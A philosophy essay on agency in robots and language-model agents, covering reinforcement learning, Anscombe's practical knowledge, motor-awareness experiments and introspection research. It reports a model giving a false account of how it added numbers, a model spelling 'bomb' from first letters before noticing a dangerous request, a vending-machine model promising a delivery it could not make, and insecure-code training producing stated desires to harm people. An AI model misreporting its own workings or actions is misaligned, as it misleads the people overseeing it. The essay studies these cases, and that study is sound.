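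The argument removes one objection to saying that the robot turns its hand for a reason, but it doesn't show that the robot does. Many things, such as digestion, happen without deliberation but not for the person's reasons. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, an agent acts for a reason only if its beliefs and desires cause the action because they make it reasonable. The robot would need something that plays this role, and a stored value of 0.8 is a poor candidate because it doesn't separate what the robot wants from what it expects to happen.

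The regress doesn't affect Butlin's account, because R-Max's algorithm searches ahead before every action without R-Max deciding to. But this makes Dung's objection more pressing, since the search is then as subpersonal as the calculation of joint torques, and Butlin needs to explain why its result gives the whole robot a reason. Language models that choose how long to reason before acting are more like the doctor. If thinking longer is something such a model does for a reason, it must sometimes respond to a reason without first reasoning about it.

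### Can training make a process the agent's own?

One possible answer to Dung is that a process belongs to an agent because of how the agent acquired it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a well-known view of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it is her own and responds to reasons.

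Fischer and Ravizza test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by asking what it would do if there were a good reason to act differently. The devaluation test addresses almost the same question. A habit that would continue whatever it led to would not count as responsive to reasons, but one that a person would break off if she smelled smoke might. Fischer and Ravizza don't require her to respond to every good reason, since people are responsible for some of the things they do against their better judgement.

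A mechanism can respond well to reasons without being the person's own. If a scientist secretly implanted a device in a woman's brain that made excellent decisions for her, those decisions would not be her doing. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. A child comes to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. She has to base this view of herself on suitable evidence. People can take responsibility in this way for their habits as well as their deliberate decisions.

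None of the robots in the earlier examples has gone through anything like this. A movement policy has no view of itself as a fair target of blame, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account the robot doesn't own the mechanism that turns its hand. But their account concerns moral responsibility, and a process might be an agent's own in a weaker sense. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* takes seriously the question of whether an agent built on reinforcement learning could be responsible at all.

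Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, keeps the idea that ownership depends on history but drops the requirement that the agent have a view of itself. His thesis, "No Agency Without Learning", is that agency requires control and that an agent has to acquire this control by learning. His example is a very simple program that defends a wall. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves, and the program has to move the same way to block it.

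The program starts with a weight of 1 for each response to each arrow, so at first it moves left or right at random. Whenever a response succeeds, its weight goes up by 1. After one success with the right arrow, the probability of moving right when that arrow appears is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10. Räz compares the program with two others. One has the correct responses built in and blocks every attack from the start. The other always moves at random and blocks half of them. He argues that neither is even a candidate for agency, because everything they do is due to their designers or to chance. The learning program's weights come from its own interactions with the attacker, so he is willing to call them its simple "reasons" for moving as it does.

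After 250 rounds, the arrows reverse their meaning, so the built-in responses are wrong every time from then on. The learning program can recover, and it recovers faster if its weights fade over time, but fading also lowers its best success rate. Räz admits that the program falls well short of full agency, since its designers chose its learning rule and the layout of its memory. He claims only that learning is necessary for agency.

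His word "reasons" is generous, because a weight of 9 records past successes just as a stored value does. The comparison better supports the claim that learning can make behaviour less attributable to a designer. Chai and Railton make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. As its developers removed human input, it played better and found moves that no human had supplied.

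Butlin thinks the kind of learning matters too. If we know how a reinforcement learner would act in every situation, we can train a second system to behave the same way by supervised learning, which adjusts a system's outputs to match correct examples. Butlin denies that the second system is an agent, because it learned to produce correct outputs one at a time, and its learning did not depend on what each output made possible later.

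This has an odd result for many robots. The movement policy in EmbodiedSkills learned from demonstrations, which is supervised learning, so it would be a mimic. But the controllers that keep humanoids balanced have often learned by trial and error in a simulator. In a robot that combined the two, small balance corrections would qualify as actions, whereas reaching for the mug might not. Butlin attributes goals to whole systems because they, rather than their parts, interact with their environments, but the difficulty remains if only the lowest layer learned from such interaction.

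Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect what text it receives next. In training on long sequences of tool calls, the model's outputs do affect what it receives next. If a refund agent learned from such training to repeat unanswered requests, because repeating them tended to get refunds completed, the repetition would satisfy Butlin's conditions for an action. An automatic retry by the software that runs the agent would not, because an engineer wrote the rule.

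Butlin says that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent because it would have no history of learning. But a manufacturer might train one robot and load its network into a thousand others. The others haven't learned anything themselves, but their networks didn't arise by chance, since the first robot's successes explain why each of them turns its hand. It seems arbitrary to say that the first robot acts and the others don't. If that is right, the learning behind a process need not have taken place in the agent that now uses it.

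### Whose adaptation is a reflex?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. They take from Dennett the idea that agents are systems moved by reasons. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. Cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

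- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap. A mouse that is aware of the change will start going left, and this kind of adaptation makes it an agent.

A thermostat doesn't adapt in this way. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to changes in the effects of actions, while a frozen policy generally doesn't. Butlin disagrees, because he asks how a system came to produce its outputs,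 and freezing a policy doesn't change its history.

In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that humans would have a different reflex if they had evolved under other conditions. In this sense, the agency behind the reflex is evolution's, just as the agency behind a thermostat is its designers'. By the same reasoning, a frozen movement policy reflects how its training process adapted. If a robot with such a policy turns its hand towards a handle that is about to break off, the turn makes sense only given what worked in training.

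This answer is reasonable for a reflex that always runs the same way, such as the knee jerk. But some reflexes depend on what a person is doing. In the experiment by Marsden and colleagues, the response to a jolt reversed when a volunteer was holding a teacup instead of gripping a table. Evolution may explain why people have a circuit that can respond in both ways, but not why it responded as it did on that occasion. That depended on the teacup in her hand, so the volunteer's current activity is also a source of the adaptation.

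Frozen policies can also be like this. A policy trained only with cheese on the left will fail when the cheese moves if it has learned to go left, but if it has learned to go wherever it sees cheese, it will succeed without any change to its network. A language model goes further when it reads that a payment service now sends every refund twice and changes its plan in response. Its network is frozen, but it still meets the informal test of acting differently when it has information that the world works differently. In these cases, training produced the ability to adapt, and the system itself does the adapting.

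### Which outputs are done for a reason

None of these writers discusses the mug robot, so the table applies their criteria to three kinds of output. The planner searches ahead with a learned model. The turn of the hand comes from stored values that the robot learned by reinforcement and its developers later froze. The joint torques and the automatic retry follow rules that engineers wrote.

| View | Planner's choice to fetch the mug | Turn of the hand from stored values | Joint torques and automatic retry |
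|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin | Done for a reason | An action, but not done for a reason | Not actions |
| Dung | Done for a reason if the robot has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons; otherwise undecided | Probably not done for a reason | Not done for a reason |
| Ashton and Franklin | Intentional | Can be intentional | Outside their argument, which concerns learned behaviour |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Done for a reason if the robot's beliefs and desires bring it about by making it reasonable | The same, and no deliberation is needed | Not done for a reason |
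| Fischer and Ravizza | The mechanism isn't the robot's own | The mechanism isn't the robot's own | The mechanism isn't the robot's own |
| Räz | A candidate for action, because it is learned | A rudimentary action with simple "reasons" | Not actions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Moved by reasons if the planner adapts to changes in what its actions lead to | The adaptation belongs to the training process | The adaptation belongs to the designers |

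The table lists the turn of the hand separately from the plan it serves, which makes the turn look less rational than it may be. A woman walking to the station doesn't have a separate reason for each step, but she takes all of them to catch a train, and would stop if she heard the train wasn't running. Her steps can be habitual and still be part of something she does for a reason. Similarly, if the planner fetches the mug for a reason, the robot can turn its hand for that reason too, even if stored values fix the angle. But the robot has no reason to prefer 30 degrees to 35.

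This only works if the plan can still affect the movement. Suppose that while the hand is turning, the planner receives a message that the person has left. If the robot stops, the person's wanting the mug was a reason for the turn as well as for the plan. But if the hand finishes turning and grasps the handle because the movement policy accepts no new subgoal until the grasp is complete, the last part of the movement continues after the robot's reason for it has gone. A person may also be unable to stop a throw in its last fraction of a second, but a robot will be unable to stop for as long as its designers have set the policy to run without checking for a new subgoal.

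## What an agent knows about its own execution

A person turning her hand to pick up a mug can usually say what she is doing without looking at her hand. Anscombe thought people have this kind of knowledge of everything they do intentionally. If she was right, whether an agent's execution is intentional depends partly on whether and how the agent knows about it.

### Knowledge without observation

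People know some things about themselves without observing them. A woman can normally tell whether her knee is bent without looking at it. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and used it to pick out the events to which her question "Why?" might apply. This criterion excludes movements of the gut, which people learn about from noises or from doctors. But it includes the jerk a body sometimes gives while falling asleep, which nobody does for a reason, so such knowledge isn't enough to make a movement intentional.

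Xu, in a thesis on *Intention*, attributes three claims to Anscombe: that a person who is doing something intentionally knows she is doing it, that she knows it without observation, and that this knowledge is practical. Anscombe illustrates the third with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list is wrong, the detective should correct it, but if butter is on the shopper's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list because it helps to produce the action it is about, which is why Anscombe, following Aquinas, calls it "the cause of what it understands".

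Part of a robot can have this structure. The subgoal "grasp the mug" helps to bring about the grasp, and if the hand closes on the glass instead, the mistake is in the grasp. But if the planner has to check the camera to report what the hand is doing, it relies on observation, as the detective does.

Critics of Anscombe object that a painter may know without observation that he intends to paint a wall yellow, but he seems to have to look to know that the wall is turning yellow. Ozaltun defends Anscombe, arguing that people do know without observation what is happening when it is their own intentional action. Newstead, in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, also defends her, by reading her claims as part of her account of actions as directed at ends.

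Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a pad to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't at all confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the later sections of *Intention*, also concludes that knowing what one is doing isn't strictly required for doing it intentionally. But the man does know that he is writing and pressing hard, so an agent may still have to know what it is doing under at least one description.

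### Corrections that people don't notice

Anscombe's man at the pump doesn't know which muscles he is contracting. Experiments show that people sometimes don't know which way their hand is moving either, even though that is much less hidden.

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked 13 people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line from a computer screen instead. On some trials, the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to one side, so participants had to steer the hand towards the other side to make the line look straight. They did this consistently, but when asked which way the hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had veered, and nine of them got the side wrong. They also did poorly in a second session, when they showed the direction by drawing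 a line with their eyes closed, so the problem wasn't just putting the movement into words.

Larger deviations can go unnoticed too. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people who were tracking a target didn't distinguish a 20-degree rotation from none, although it changed their movements. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. People who notice a change may also notice it late. Castiello and colleagues found that people became aware that a target had jumped more than 200 milliseconds after their hands had begun to correct for it.

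Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, doubt that people monitor their movements as poorly as this suggests. They asked 31 people to move a cursor to a target with a joystick, and made the cursor deviate on 79% of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. Participants corrected for the deviations whether or not they noticed them. They reported 67% of the deviations, and wrongly reported one on 17% of the undisturbed trials. When they missed a deviation, they rated their confidence in their answer lower the larger it was. So some information about the deviation affected their judgement even when they denied it had happened.

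This shows that awareness of execution comes in degrees, but it doesn't rescue Anscombe's claim at this level. Participants who were less confident in answering "no deviation" did not thereby know that their hand had veered left. They also got some of their information by observing the cursor.

Typists also relied on observation in another experiment by Logan and Crump, published in *Science* in 2010. As skilled typists copied words, a computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When the researchers asked about errors, typists took credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted mistakes. But their fingers slowed down after real errors, including those the computer had corrected, and not after inserted ones. Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors by two processes, one that depends on the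 screen and one that depends on the keystrokes.

A typist in this experiment knows which word she is typing, but her belief about whether she typed it correctly depends on what the screen shows. Her knowledge of the keyboard is also limited. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists who had to imagine the keyboard judged the relative positions of letters more slowly and less accurately than typists who could look at it or type the letters first.

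### The sense of agency

Typists who take the blame for a computer's mistakes have a false impression of what they did. Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's own actions, and events through them, the sense of agency. The best-known explanation of it is the comparator model:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles, and a copy of the command to an internal model of the body.
2. The internal model predicts what the senses should register, such as the path of the arm.
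3. The brain subtracts this prediction from what the senses do register.
4. If nothing is left over, the person experiences the movement as her own.

If a woman's brain predicts that her hand will move 20 cm and it does, the difference is zero. If somebody pushes her hand 5 cm further, the extra 5 cm is a sign of an outside cause. Some researchers add that people are normally aware of the movement they predicted rather than the one they made, which would help explain why Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants thought their hands had moved in a nearly straight line.

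A difference of zero is no signal, so it is unclear how it could produce a positive experience of being in control. The sense of agency also seems to depend partly on what happens after the action. People who press a key to produce a tone tend to judge that the press happened slightly later than it did. In 2008, James Moore and Patrick Haggard varied how likely a press was to produce a tone. When a tone was likely, people made this error even if no tone followed, so they must have been predicting one. When a tone was less likely, they made the error only if one followed, which suggests that the tone changed their experience of a press they had already made.

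The sense of agency isn't the same as agency. Typists can feel responsible for errors they didn't make, and some people with psychosis act but experience their actions as under somebody else's control. The terminology can hide this difference. *Reaching Into the Unknown* (Gozli and Dolcini, 2018) uses "agency" for a person's awareness that an outcome resulted from her own action, and "control" for her awareness of how her movements are linked to outcomes. Someone who presses an unmarked button and sees a light come on has agency in this sense, but not control. The distinction is useful, but both terms concern what a person is aware of, and she could have pressed the button without being aware that she had turned on a light.

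Engineers can build a comparator into a machine. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent with a "sense of control" based on how well it predicts the effects of its actions. One layer of the agent handles movement and another handles strategy. Each has its own measure of control, which affects how the layer weighs new evidence against its predictions. Kahl and colleagues don't claim that the agent subjectively experiences control.

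A similar measure could help the mug robot detect that somebody had bumped its arm, but it wouldn't settle whose action a movement was. Suppose a remote operator turns the robot's hand with a joystick, and the commands reach the motors through the same channel as the robot's own. The comparator would receive a copy of each command, predict the movement correctly and find no difference. It would therefore classify the turn as the robot's, although the operator made it.

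### How a language model says it adds

Language models can answer questions about what they are doing, and researchers can compare those answers with what happens inside the model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it had to end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

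The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text and are not connected to the pathways that produce its sums. Other models also add by methods that aren't taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

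People also can't say how they retrieve the fact that 6 and 9 make 15. But someone who says she carried the 1 normally did carry it, because carrying is a step she takes knowingly. The model described steps it hadn't taken, whereas the man at the pump, when asked about his muscles, at least says he wasn't aware of contracting them. Still, the model was right that it was adding 36 and 59, though wrong about how it did so.

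In another of the researchers' examples, a model found out what it had written by reading it. They asked the same model to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and to say how to make one. Separate processes contributed letters, and the model didn't internally represent the whole word before writing it. It then began to answer, and stopped only at the start of its next sentence, after its output had activated its representations of a dangerous request. By Anscombe's test, the model may have been joining first letters intentionally, but it wasn't intentionally writing "bomb", just as a man who doesn't know that a plank is Smith's can saw it intentionally without intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

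### Words that the model didn't choose

A model might also know what it meant to write without reading the text. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025. The researchers gave a Claude model a sentence and asked it to say a word that came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, they inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident.

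The model could have reached this answer just by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an odd reply. To test this, Lindsey went back to the point where the model was reading the sentence and added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread. The model then tended to say that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why it had thought of bread.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the planted word's pattern at certain layers of the network made the model disown the word significantly less often. Patterns for other words served as a control, to check that the effect didn't come from interference in general. Adding the right pattern after the planted word, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal activity before the word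 appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

Lindsey suggests that a mechanism in the model checks whether the word that appeared fits what the model had been about to say. This mechanism is close to a comparator, and one can fool it in a similar way. But the typists' false reports matched what was on the screen, whereas the model's false claim matched an altered internal state. In this respect, the model's answer is less like observation than the typists' were.

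G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for something similar in openly available models. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain about the next word. It is 0 if one word has all the probability, and about 0.69 if two words have equal probability and no others are possible. Five models answered the same questions, and each had lower entropy when processing its own answers than any other model's. The difference was close to zero in the smallest models tested, and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with around 70 billion parameters. The models also tended to settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer. When the researchers inserted an opening on a different topic, entropy rose.

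These models could also report whether somebody had planted part of their answer, but they did so through a separate mechanism that became active only just before they had to judge. Logan and Crump similarly found that typists' finger movements and their reports depend on different processes. A model may behave differently depending on whether it wrote a passage, even if it answers a question about the passage incorrectly.

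Most of the other work from 2026 concerns a related test, in which researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects an injected thought. In Lindsey's version, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection in large open models but found that the models often couldn't identify the concept and tended to guess common, concrete ones instead.

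Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect interference with their internal states in particular. They added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models may therefore be detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. Such a rule might be very accurate without involving any representation of the system's own states.

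*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) suggests, even more simply, that some successes occur because the injection makes certain answers more likely whatever the question. Lindsey checked for this in Opus 4.1 and found that injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* also found some evidence for introspection. A small open model identified the sentence researchers had interfered with, out of ten, far more often than chance, but only when they interfered in its early layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports detection with no false alarms and traces it to a process spread across many parts of the network, which makes a simple artefact less likely.

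These doubts weaken the planted-word experiment less, because Lindsey didn't ask the model about interference. Detecting a mismatch between an intended word and an actual one is useful even if the mechanism is simple. But Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the model also represents its own state as such, and he doesn't claim to have shown this directly.

Anscombe would probably have a different objection, that a model checking a word against a record of its earlier activity is still finding out what it did, only by looking inward instead of at the page. Practical knowledge should be part of what produces the word. But the record here is of the state that would normally have produced the word, so the model isn't simply in the detective's position. The experiment also concerns which word the model meant, not how it produces words. The addition study did examine how the model produced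 its answers, and the model's account of that was wrong.

### Does ignorance make a movement somebody else's?

Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants didn't know that their hands were veering, so one could conclude that the veering wasn't something they did. On this view, people know what they are doing without observation, and this distinguishes their actions from bodily processes such as digestion, which they can learn about only as other people can. If a woman can find out which way her hand went only by examining the evidence, the veering seems no more hers than her digestion is. For the same reason, the turn of the robot's hand wouldn't be the robot's own action unless the robot had something like knowledge of it.

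But this treats ignorance of one description as ignorance of the whole event. The woman knew that she was drawing a straight line, and on those trials she drew it by moving her hand to the left. If Anscombe and Davidson are right that one event can have many descriptions, the leftward movement was her action, although she didn't intend it under that description. Digesting her lunch is different because she doesn't do it intentionally under any description.

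The second view is more convincing. The first would exclude from the agent's actions much of what makes a practised movement skilful, such as the small corrections that participants made on every tilted trial without knowing it. It also has trouble with the finger movements of a skilled typist, who knows that she is typing "the" but can't easily say where the keys are. However, the second view covers only movements that are part of something the agent knows it is doing. The calculation of a movement is a different event from the movement, and neither the woman nor the robot needs to know of it under any description. So the knowledge test can exclude the calculation of joint torques from what the robot does without excluding the turn of its hand.

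It is harder to establish that learned agents know what they are doing under any description. When a language model writes "I am issuing the refund" as it requests the payment, its statement is at least a candidate for such a description, because the stated plan also helps to produce the request. For a robot with a planner, the subgoal is a similar candidate. A single policy that only outputs joint positions can't report anything, but this alone doesn't show that it lacks such knowledge. Anscombe allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it can't express any knowledge of what it is doing.

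The test also gives different results for the broken glass and the double refund. If the robot knew it was fetching the mug, the sweep of its hand that hit the glass was part of something it knew it was doing. The second payment was a separate event that the model did not know about under any description. If a later prompt mentioned the retry, the model would learn of the payment by reading about it, just as the customer would.

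## Tool calls, runtimes and the boundary of the agent

If the refund model reads about the second payment in a later prompt, it learns either what it did or what the software around it did, depending on where the agent ends. A person's skin usually marks the boundary well enough, but a learned agent does almost everything through other systems, some of which also pursue goals.

### Limbs, instruments and delegates

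A woman can raise a flag with her arm, with a pulley, or by asking her brother to do it. Each way of raising it has its own test:

- A limb is something she moves without doing anything else in order to move it, and she senses the movement as it happens. If we ask how she lifted her arm, she can only answer that she lifted it.
- She has to move a limb to work an instrument, and the instrument has no aims. If she pulls the rope in the same way, the pulley does the same thing unless it breaks.
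- A delegate has plans of its own. She can make exactly the same request, and the result may still depend on what the delegate wants or believes. If her brother finds the flag embarrassing, it may stay down.

A code interpreter is an instrument because it runs the programs a language model writes exactly as written, mistakes included. A payment service is usually an instrument too, even though it belongs to another organisation. It may reject refunds above a certain amount, but a fixed limit isn't a plan. If a clerk reviews larger refunds, however, a model that requests one is relying on a delegate, and it may have no information that a person is involved.

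Sub-agents, such as those in Cutscene Agent, behave like delegates in that they receive a task in words and plan their own steps.

A motor policy is harder to classify. It resembles a delegate of the planner above it, since it receives a subgoal and works out how to achieve it. But it also resembles part of the robot's limb, because the robot as a whole doesn't do anything else in order to move its arm. Some of the policies that Fei and colleagues tested carried on with the original task when the instruction named a different object. That failure is consistent with either classification, since an uncooperative brother and a jammed pulley can both fail to do what someone wants.

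### Feedback through another agent's brain

The brother helps by performing an action of his own, but philosophers have also imagined helpers whose actions form part of the movement of somebody else's body. In Christopher Peacocke's 1979 example, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's brain to learn which movement she intends, then decides to produce that movement and stimulates the nerves to her muscles. Her arm rises just as she intended, but it seems wrong to say she raised it. John Bishop calls such cases "heteromesial" because the path from intention to movement runs through a second agent's intentional action.

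Peacocke proposed to exclude every path that runs through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this is arbitrary, using Bishop's example of an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant is acting intentionally, yet it seems clear that the patient raises her own arm.

Bishop thinks feedback explains the difference. People adjust their movements by sensing where their limbs are. When the assistant holds the wires, these sensory signals still reach the patient's brain. In Peacocke's case, if they reach anyone, they reach the neurophysiologist, who makes the adjustments. Bishop therefore requires that any feedback return to the agent's own central mental processes "if to anyone's".

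But the neurophysiologist could pass the signals on to the patient. Both brains would then receive them, so Bishop's condition wouldn't distinguish this case from ordinary action. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that Bishop can't dismiss this possibility, because he already allows the assistant to connect brain and arm. Bishop might do better to require that the patient be able to use the signals, since a patient who can feel her arm rising but can't correct it is only a spectator. This requirement would bring his condition close to Frankfurt's idea of guidance.

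A planner above a separately trained motor policy has the same structure. During a grasp, the policy receives the camera and joint signals and makes the corrections. If the planner were an agent in its own right, the grasp would not be its basic action, just as the arm movement was not the patient's. Sending the planner every camera image would be like passing the signals on to the patient, and wouldn't help unless the planner could intervene in time.

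If the agent is the whole robot, the feedback returns to part of the agent. This may satisfy Bishop's condition, although he requires the signals to reach *central* processes, and a motor policy may not be central enough. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* points out that we could also treat the patient and the neurophysiologist as parts of one larger system. That seems forced, because they were separate agents before the experiment. Treating a planner and a policy as one system is more natural, because neither can fetch a mug alone.

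Even a helper without intentions can undermine someone's agency. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, compares two devices that a surgeon might implant in a man's brain. One is a reliable prosthesis that replaces damaged tissue, restores his ability to make decisions and becomes a working part of him. The other carries out his intentions only when they agree with the surgeon's. This second device has no intentions of its own, but it implements the surgeon's by proxy, so Buckareff denies that the resulting behaviour is an exercise of the man's agency.

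The two devices behave differently only when the man and the surgeon want different things, and the same test works for learned agents. A motor policy that adapts its grasp to each new subgoal is like the prosthesis. The automatic retry in the refund case is more like the surgeon's second device, because it does what an engineer wanted regardless of the model's plan. This usually makes no difference, since the model's plan also requires its requests to get through.

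Buckareff also considers neuroscientists who have pledged always to help the man achieve his goals. He thinks they are like the prosthesis, except that they share responsibility for the result. Bishop points out that a neurophysiologist who merely adopts a policy of matching a patient's intentions still decides how the patient's body moves. A motor policy with frozen weights has no such discretion, which is a reason to regard it as part of the robot.

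### The model alone

The narrowest candidate for the agent in the refund case is the language model, which reads the complaint and writes the plan. But Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that "the model" can mean several things. It can mean the mathematical function defined by the network's design and weights. This function doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of goals describes it well. It can also mean the hardware that runs the network, but successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one processor can handle many conversations at once.

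A more plausible option is what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes something similar, a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a conversation. The main difference is that a quasi-agent survives if the service switches to another model partway through, whereas a virtual instance does not.

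These distinctions affect what counts as delegation. Suppose the refund model hands some of its work to a sub-agent that runs on the same weights. It has delegated the work to a second agent if agents are virtual instances, but to itself if the agent is the mathematical function.

Jonathan Birch doubts that any of these candidates lasts through a conversation. He argues that the steps are separate processing events, and that little connects them except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries information forward internally. When it processes a token, which is a word or part of a word, it retrieves information that it computed at earlier tokens. They calculate the number of these connections for the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers and 8 connections per layer to each earlier token:

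8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

Each connection carries 128 numbers, so the refund model's reading of the complaint can influence its request through more than the words of its plan. Birch could correctly respond that another copy of the model would recompute the same information from the transcript. This shows that the connections are reproducible, but Birch needs them to be absent or to carry too little information to matter.

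*Transforming Agency*, which applies embodied theories of mind to language models, raises a more serious objection. It argues that a model isn't an autonomous agent because its own activity doesn't produce or maintain it, it doesn't generate its own goals, and it isn't fully the source of its interactions with its environment. The first two requirements would also exclude most robots. The third is harder to dismiss in the refund case, because the model can't pay anybody without the runtime, which starts the model, assembles what it reads and sends what it writes. The runtime's control over when the model runs and what it reads also makes it unlike an ordinary instrument, such as a pen used to write a cheque.

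### The character the model presents

Another candidate is the helpful assistant that seems to be writing to the customer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish this character from both the model and the whole AI system. They think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if attributing them to the model is risky.

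One piece of evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common as tasks, but someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, this broader effect disappears, since doing what was asked doesn't suggest malice. The training seems to change what sort of character the model simulates. If so, the fairness that leads to a refund may also belong to the character.

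Birch regards the character as an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the character against him, but also gives an example of how a character could fail to be an agent. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard who follows her everywhere. We can predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want, but neither character has a mind, because the players' minds explain the game more simply and reliably. The Assistant might likewise have no mind, if the language model explains the conversation more simply and reliably than the Assistant's wants do.

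Keeling and Street deny this because they think nobody could efficiently predict a conversation from the workings of the model, whereas attributing beliefs and desires to the character allows good predictions. In their view, the character emerges from the interaction between the user and one or more models, so it can survive a change of model. It is hard to identify the refund agent with such a character, because if the software processes written complaints overnight, there may be no conversation from which a character could emerge.

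The version Marks and colleagues describe doesn't need a conversation partner, since the model can simulate the Assistant without one. But they leave open whether the model has agency of its own apart from the character. If it does, the model may be more like Roberta, and the refund may be its doing rather than the Assistant's.

A character can also appear to do things that nothing in the system can do. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Even if the story went on to describe the delivery, no products would reach the customer. To find out whether the Assistant has really issued a refund, we have to look at the requests that left the system, which the character can't send by itself.

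### The model with its runtime

People who build these systems often use "agent" for the whole arrangement. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes the language model as a component that the agent uses for understanding, reasoning and writing. If a company replaces the model, the agent persists because its tools, memory and policies remain. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also use the term for modular systems that combine models with tools and databases, though they think such systems are still more like passive tools than actors that take initiative.

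The argument from replacing the model is weaker than it looks. *Context Engineering* acknowledges that a prompt that works well with a large model may work unpredictably with a smaller one. If the replacement treats customers quite differently, we could just as well say that a new agent has taken over the old one's job and files.

A better argument comes from "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas someone else would recall it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. More generally, they argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened inside a person's head, we should also count it when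 it happens outside.

The stored record of a customer's earlier complaints is a fairly close parallel to Otto's notebook. The automatic retry is a weaker one, even though we would probably count the repetition as the model's own if the model had learned to repeat unanswered requests, instead of the runtime containing that rule. One reason is that Otto consults his notebook and trusts it, whereas the refund model never consults the retry rule and may have no information that the rule exists.

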